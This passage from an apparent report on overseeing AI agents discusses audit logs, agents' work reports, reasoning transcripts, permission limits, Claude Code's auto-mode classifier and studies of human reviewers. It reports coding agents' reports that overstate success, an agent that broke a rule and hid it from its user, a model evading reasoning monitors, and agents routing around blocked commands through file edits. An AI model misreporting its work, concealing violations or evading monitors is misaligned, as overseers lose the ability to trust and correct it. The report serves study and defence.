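A receipt still covers only what its issuer knows. In the double-payment trace, the bank's receipt would correctly confirm that €8,400 went to the right supplier. The warehouse's delivery list is the useful outside record, because it shows that the second half of the order has not arrived.

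### Four hundred hours of reading a day

Suppose each of the bank's 10,000 daily payments has a trace of 600 words, which is modest if the trace includes the email and the invoice. The traces would total 6 million words a day and take 400 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each person read for seven hours a day, the bank would need about 57 people, and they would have no time left to look anything up.

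Reading only the 213 payments that the evaluator flags takes about 8.5 hours. The reviewer in the earlier example had three minutes for each of these payments. Reading 600 words takes 2 minutes and 24 seconds, which leaves 36 seconds to compare documents and decide.

A legal commentary on Mondaq uses the term "audit illusion" for the belief that storing agent logs amounts to oversight. It recommends random checks outside the normal queue, and audits that look for cases where an agent got the right answer for the wrong reason. Someone would still have to read a few whole traces for those audits. For the other traces, people tend to read the agent's own account of what it did.

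### What agents' reports leave out

When a coding agent finishes, it normally writes a message describing what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, or about 65 for each session that had any. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model was used to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

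Omissions aren't always a fault, since a developer doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened. But the reports left out about the same share whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers couldn't treat a thin report as a sign of trouble. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done, which makes readers most likely to be misled when the work has departed from the plan.

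Agents' reports on their work also contain claims that the logs don't support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the conversation and tool records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They also examined a separate set of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. Of these, 69% overstated success. One agent said its change would ensure that a database's tables existed. The agent had made the change, but the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user discovered this only when the same errors came back.

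The 37% includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. A report that a fix works would count if the agent had tested only part of the fix. Yang and colleagues drew their reports from the same collection of coding sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies are not independent. Agents that do other work, such as paying invoices, may report more or less accurately. Still, a company has little reason to treat an agent's summary as a record of what happened.

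According to the summary of the double-payment trace, the agent found no duplicate. The only clue to what went wrong is the exact search term, which appears in entry 3 but not in the summary. Tang and colleagues say that reviewers who read the agent's own narrative tend to rubber-stamp it, and would give them a case file assembled from the record instead. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes generated reports that link each positive finding to an entry in the trace and separate the agent's own words from what other systems returned. With a link to entry 3, a reviewer could see how narrow the search was, but links don't help with events that the report omits.

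### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include that text. The model generates this text just as it generates a summary, so it may not show why the agent acted, even though it looks like the best source for that. A developer that trains the model on its reasoning also risks making that reasoning less useful as evidence.

Google says in its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it doesn't train directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and doesn't use the monitors' output as a training signal. According to thezvi, Argon can still often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A deployer that buys a model can ask the vendor whether it trains against its monitors, but usually can't check the answer.

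Reasoning text can also leave out what influenced an answer, though how often is unclear. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. They did so 69.7% of the time according to one method of classifying the reasoning, and 82.6% according to another. The models also seemed to acknowledge hints more often in their reasoning than in the answers users see, but this comparison is rough because it relied on keyword matching.

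An agent's reasoning is worth keeping because it can contain evidence that no other part of the log has. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an online post, describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool, broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. Its reasoning mentioned the rule, an acceptable alternative and the concealment. Anyone who read only the output would have missed all three. This is a single case, and a reader can conclude very little from reasoning that mentions no problem.

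### Whether to keep the reasoning

Tang and colleagues advise banks not to rely on an agent's stored reasoning, which they call "closer to a liability than to proof." They would keep the structured decision and its inputs. In their view, a regulator wants to know which version of which rule the bank applied and to what data, and has no use for ideas that appear briefly in the model's reasoning. Stored reasoning may also repeat a customer's private details or include a discarded idea that would look bad in court.

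In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues that a log of an agent's actions contains almost nothing about why it took them, and that people need those reasons when something goes wrong. In his hypothetical example, an agent repairs a network fault but also makes three other changes, and the person who reads the log the next morning assumes that all is well. The better log he describes includes the agent's reasoning, but it also lists every change, and that list alone would have revealed the other three.

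Complaints from developers who lost access to a model's reasoning are stronger evidence that it helps people find the causes of problems. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that when Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, one user said they could no longer diagnose problems accurately. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another user said they had often seen in the reasoning that a model had misunderstood a request or failed to process a document, even when its answer read as if it had found the document. The summaries reduced this to lines such as "I am completing this task". These are annoyed customers' complaints, not measurements, but they describe specific faults that people found in the full reasoning and could not find in the summaries.

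The two sides mostly want the log for different purposes. The wholesaler's bank needs inputs, rule versions, approvals and receipts to prove to a regulator that a payment followed the rules, and an unreliable explanation adds nothing to that proof. An engineer trying to find out why an agent keeps matching invoices to the wrong orders needs ideas about the cause. The agent's logged reasoning can suggest one even if it isn't fully accurate, because the engineer can test it by changing the suspected input and running the agent again to see whether the mistake disappears.

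A bank could therefore keep the reasoning for a limited time and the structured record for longer. The hash chain in *aiAuthZ* allows this because it covers a hash of each entry's sensitive contents, not the encrypted contents themselves. The software can erase the contents after a set period and the chain will still verify. But a bank whose vendor supplies only summarised reasoning can't keep the original, so its engineers will have to rely on a model-written summary when they investigate mistakes.

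## Tests of automated guardrails and model-based evaluators

The catch rates in the payment example were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for the two automated layers using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Fixed rules stopped every violation they covered, but reduced useful work by between 0 and 18 percentage points. The results for model-based evaluators depended heavily on the test, and one product's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81% across tests.

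### What fixed rules can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the safety requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, the software can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

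They then ran the agents with and without these rules in the software. In both cases, the agent's instructions contained the full policy.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Success rate, instructions only | Success rate, fixed rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
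| Car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When the software enforced the rules, no violations were possible, because it rejected every request that would have broken one. The first column of percentages is more informative because it shows how often agents broke rules that they had only in writing. The medical agent broke rules in 62% of 50 tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions a "Pretty Please" request.

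The agents also completed more tasks with the rules, although the airline gains were small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because a blocked agent received an error message explaining what was wrong, and could then try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

The other 26% of requirements concerned tone, such as remaining neutral; told the agent not to make things up; required it to follow steps in a certain order; or needed common sense, such as not offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". A company can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that software can enforce. For example, it could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would shut out most customers with a good claim.

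Fixed rules probably cover less of an agent's work when its tasks are broader. *ActPlane* (2026) analysed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents, and found that 74% of policy statements depended on context that nobody could specify in advance. It proposes that agents write rules as they work and that the operating system enforce them, for example by blocking an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed. *Progent* (2025) similarly uses a language model to update the list of permitted tool calls at each step, so that an agent might be allowed to message only Alice.

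In these designs a model writes the rule that a fixed check applies, so any mistakes the model makes end up in the rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for vetting tools, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces a wrong decision. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), formal policy languages also can't express ideas such as "sensitive" or "harmful", whose meaning depends on context.

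People who write permission rules in advance may leave most decisions for later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond its task. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions came back to them for approval, and they approved many of them. Their "allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than people who approved every action individually, and 14.5 points fewer than a group that had a model review the agent's actions.

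### Useful work lost to permission limits

Each of Hong and colleagues' rules targeted a specific violation. Companies also use broad limits on what any program can reach, and these block legitimate work too. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without such limits. Under the strictest policy, agents could connect only to approved network addresses, could write only to a small part of the file system and had no administrator rights.

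Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Costs rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%, and Grok 4.5, whose success rate fell least, had the largest increase. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. The benchmark's scoring rejected a few correct solutions, so the true falls in success rate were slightly smaller.

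Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or finished with a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early. A company that tightens permissions may therefore receive more finished but incorrect work, which is harder to notice than an agent that reports it is stuck.

Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the limits, so the agents encountered them only as ordinary software errors. Hong and colleagues gave their agents an explanation, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two results. If so, the wholesaler should have its payment system return "this account is not on file" instead of a generic failure code.

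*Permission Denied* doesn't measure how much harm the limits prevented, so it can't show whether they were worth the lost work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes a way to turn written instructions into enforceable rules, reports from field testing that developers switch protections off entirely when policies are too restrictive.

### Claude Code's auto mode

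Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, but Anthropic believes many users had stopped reading them. Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

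Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check by the classifier. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, and edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and most other actions.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. On Anthropic's test data, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of unwanted ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

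Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a database or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually needs only one more attempt to continue the task.

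Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not, and compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with the correct ones. They found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did.

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
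| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | – |
| Invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier examined | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The tests differ mainly in how ambiguous the user's permission was. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues filled their test with such requests, so it concentrated on a weakness that Anthropic had already described. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions should expect results closer to those of Ji and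 colleagues.

More than a third of the actions in the test were edits to project files, which the classifier never examined. Agents sometimes used these edits to get the same result as a command that was blocked or missing. In tasks about clearing up old files, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped.

Anthropic's figure of 17% is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

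Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues published their results in April. The safety company Apollo Research tested it on synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

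In the study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, while paid testers blocked far fewer. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In another company's test of hidden instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effect.

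Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Evaluators can miss the same problem because they all receive the same incomplete information. Suppose a coding agent proposes the command "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in some projects that might include the source code. Evaluators that read only the request and the command can't tell whether the source code would be deleted.

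In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several approval systems on two benchmarks. The first has 682 programming tasks in which doing what the user asked can cause harm. The second has 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool that the agent runs, plus 102 harmless versions with identical requests and commands, so blocking a harmless version is always a false alarm. The researchers also tested their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives a model a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and undoes them otherwise.

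| Approval system | First benchmark: ended in harm | First benchmark: safely completed | Hidden harm: ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (model) | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
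| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (model) | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Every row used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Auto mode ran inside Claude Code with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's own version.

CARE reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm by 4.7 percentage points, but it also reduced the share that the agent completed safely by 9.5 points. None of the five systems that judged only text did much better on the first benchmark, and most of them allowed almost everything on the hidden-harm tasks. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on those tasks, so it raised no false alarms.

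Making such an evaluator stricter doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the full conversation but no report of the effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked the dangerous command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The report cost about a fifth of a cent per task. A company with two text-only evaluators could therefore gain more from showing one of them the effects than from buying a third.

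The bank couldn't use this method for payments because it can't take them back, but the evaluator can at least see the amount and the account in a payment request. The method would suit an agent that runs a month-end script, because the evaluator can't tell from the script's name which records it will change. The bank could run the script on a copy of the accounts and show the evaluator the differences.

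Evaluators may also favour work that resembles their own. In experiments described earlier, they tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, particularly from models in the same family. A report of observed effects reduces the agent's influence over the evidence, but a model still has to decide whether the effects are acceptable. Filters can do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks includes such attackers.

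### Whether to intervene before an irreversible action

Blocking a bad action doesn't ensure that the agent will then do the right thing. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured both the blocking and what followed in the simulated back office of an online shop. Agents handled refunds for late deliveries, product recalls and reports of damaged stock, with traps such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one. A supervisor model followed a recorded run and, before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, had to let the agent proceed or substitute one action of its own. It could intervene only once and wasn't given any information about whether the run would fail. Runs averaged 17 of these decisions.

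To judge an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulated shop to the moment before the action, made the supervisor's substitution and let the original agent continue. They ran this five times and also replayed the agent's own action five times, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the intervention and one of five without it, the effect is 60 percentage points. The method needs no human labels or model judge, because a program can compare the shop's final records with the correct ones.

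| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs | Average effect on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 points |

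These models intervened in almost every run that was going to fail and in few of the others, which makes them excellent evaluators by the measures in the first two columns. But even the best supervisor raised the success rate by less than half. A company might get most of the benefit by using these models only to stop the agent and call a person. If it let them correct the agent, many runs would still fail.

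The weakest live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the better models at explaining failures afterwards. When it saw a complete run and knew the run had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. In live supervision, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them. Still, a company shouldn't choose a live evaluator based on how well it explains failures afterwards.

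Canale and Soulis selected failures that recurred when they repeated the task, and all of them came from fairly weak agents. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of the tasks at the first attempt, but found none that recurred reliably enough to use. The results are therefore weak evidence about the occasional mistakes of a good agent. The false alarm rates are also uncertain. Claude Haiku's rate of 4% is based on only 25 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

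### Where errors begin in long runs

An evaluator that checks only the final irreversible action may run long after the mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the trace often already contained the evidence against an error. They also recorded where each error began. In the runs from Who&When, the larger of their two collections, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible two-thirds of a run later. Across the whole study, 42% of the errors were bad decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as results for a search that never took place, and 11% were observations that the agent misread or dropped.

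In one trace, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply. An evaluator that looked at any one of those turns alone would have seen an agent waiting for an answer and missed the earlier mistake.

Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the problem returned in another form. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have fixed the error in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the task description, so the agent would have repeated it.

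Wang and colleagues also used their annotating model to judge which controls could have reached each error. The independent evaluator described earlier ranked first. A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed before the run starts, could have reached 67% of the errors. Rechecking the agent's beliefs against the actual system could have reached 43%, a rule for ending stalled runs 40%, and a requirement to record the source of every stored fact 38%. Under that last requirement, the accounts agent could store a supplier's bank account only with a link to the document it came from. Several of these controls are fixed rules, but they apply to the agent's working notes, not to the payment.

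Who&When, from 2025, also tests whether a model can find the error that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs in which people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Canale and Soulis report that models' accuracy at naming the step remains low. But the labels are questionable. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the error began before the step that people had marked as decisive. In 25 other cases from the full collection, the model provider's content filter had ended the run, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these, the agent labelled as responsible was not the one that crashed.

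Models can also do well on such tests without understanding the failure. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests of this kind. On their own benchmark, they ranked 13 models in two ways. GPT-6 Astra came first at naming the step that most other models chose, but eighth at choosing a correction that made the run succeed. A high score for locating errors is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator could help a company fix them.

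### How much human review two similar agents need

An agent can reduce the work of human reviewers if its confidence shows which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the system either accepted the verdict or sent it to a clinician.

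For each agent, the researchers looked for the policy that required the least human review while making the agent and clinicians together at least 76% reliable. They chose each policy using one set of cases and tested it on another to guard against overfitting. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.

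For a hospital with 1,000 audits, that is 392 human reviews with one agent and 296 with the other. A buyer who compared only the agents' accuracy would have chosen the one that needs almost a third more reviews. Neither figure would transfer to supplier payments, because the percentages depend on the study's assumptions about the reviewers and the target still allows almost one wrong verdict in four. But the bank could run the same comparison on its own past cases.

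### Benchmark results and a company's own tasks

A benchmark usually contains far more failures than ordinary work. In *ReplayRCA*, 62 of the 87 supervised runs were going to fail, whereas only 0.5% of the bank's payments are bad. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 8% of the good runs, which did little harm in the test. At that rate, the bank would get almost 800 false alarms a day for 50 bad payments.

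Benchmarks also rarely test a company's rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 49 contained no policy and 19 contained only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. One benchmark counted it correct for an agent to refuse a question about a sales lead and to answer an almost identical one. An evaluator's score on such a test depends partly on whether its verdicts happen to match what the test's designers wanted. The wholesaler needs to know whether its evaluator will detect four invoices for €9,600, and it can't learn that from a public score.

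Benchmarks also usually don't account for how much a mistake costs. A missed €50 overpayment and a missed €9,000 theft each count as one miss. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent did nothing that affected a shared or outside system, so those runs can't show how well anyone repairs a payment that has already gone out.

The company therefore has to test the layers on its own work, and may not have enough bad cases. By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to catch every one of about 60 bad payments before the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. The bank would see that many in two days, if somebody could identify them. The wholesaler would need five years if it has one bad payment a month. It could test with invented errors instead, but they might not resemble real ones.

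## Experiments with people who oversee agents

The payment example assumed that a human reviewer rejects 80% of the bad payments in the queue. People did worse in the two experiments closest to that job. In one, they caught 54% of a web agent's wrong answers. In the other, they fixed 39% of the silent defects in a coding agent's work. A silent defect is an error with no visible sign of failure, as when a program passes its tests but gives the wrong total. Neither figure is reliable enough for a company to use in its own calculations, because the participants were few, worked for a single session and had no job or money at stake. The experiments are more useful for learning where people's checks go wrong.

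### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. The agent writes out each step, adds summaries, saves screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

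In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

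Participants found the traces long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or read the trace only if the answer seemed odd.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each display was tested on its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

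The participants' written reasons are better evidence. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not how badly the agent carried out a step.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants checked eight answers each, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per answer.

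| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

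Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the paper's averages.

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. Accuracy rose slightly, only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the ordinary trace. People who accepted a wrong answer were considerably more confident in it with the new display. With so few participants, most of these effects are uncertain, and even the time saved could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

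The display's green ticks are one likely cause of that confidence. The researchers marked each requirement by hand according to the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. The wholesaler could make the same mistake with an approval screen that shows a tick beside "matches purchase order". That tick would be useful evidence only if separate software had compared the two documents.

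### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Some skipped checks on purpose when a task didn't matter much. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. One pointed out that even a long exchange can be thoughtless if the person types little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

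The researchers then gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that passed the automated checks but broke a requirement (a silent defect), and one that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem (a visible failure). Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

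The paper distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight means they found and fixed the defect.

A reviewer can score well on the first two measures and still let the error through. Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects in place, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually also checked something.

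| How far the check got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop is between doing a check and doing a relevant one. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example might not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Choosing that test requires thinking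 about what could be wrong with this particular program.

Similarly, a reviewer could search for earlier payments of €8,400 to the same supplier and discover that the wholesaler had paid an invoice twice, which repeating the agent's search for the invoice number would not reveal.

Knowledge of the work seems to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore probably choose a reviewer who knows supplier accounts over one who knows AI tools. The choice of defects mattered even more, as the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

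Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This somewhat supports Singapore's suggestion that companies track how quickly reviewers respond. However, people who found a defect also had to repair it, so they spent some of the extra time on the repair. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good checks from bad ones.

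A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence, but a company that tests its reviewers just after an incident may get an unusually good result.

### Automation bias

Psychologists measured people's excessive trust in automation long before companies had AI agents. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA in the 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong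 and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the automation didn't report it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students made commission errors by following 3.92 of these on average, even though the other instruments contradicted the aid.

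Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for the others. A company could likewise be right to install an evaluator even if it makes its reviewers less alert. But the reviewers will be least useful for the payments that the evaluator misses, which is where the company most needs them.

A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a bad payment because the evaluator didn't flag it. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting an agent's statement that an invoice matches an order when the documents on the screen show that it doesn't. Reviewers are probably more tempted to rely on the automation than the students were, because the students could check a gauge at a glance and a reviewer may have to open several files. But the students lost nothing by missing a simulated event.

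Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly improve or worsen it. Those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs that they expected but that had not been there. If a payment goes wrong, a reviewer's honest memory of checking the invoice may therefore be unreliable.

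### Rare errors

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for targets such as tools. Accuracy was poor when targets were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) gives the usual explanation: people who rarely find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who almost never stops a good payment isn't necessarily careful.

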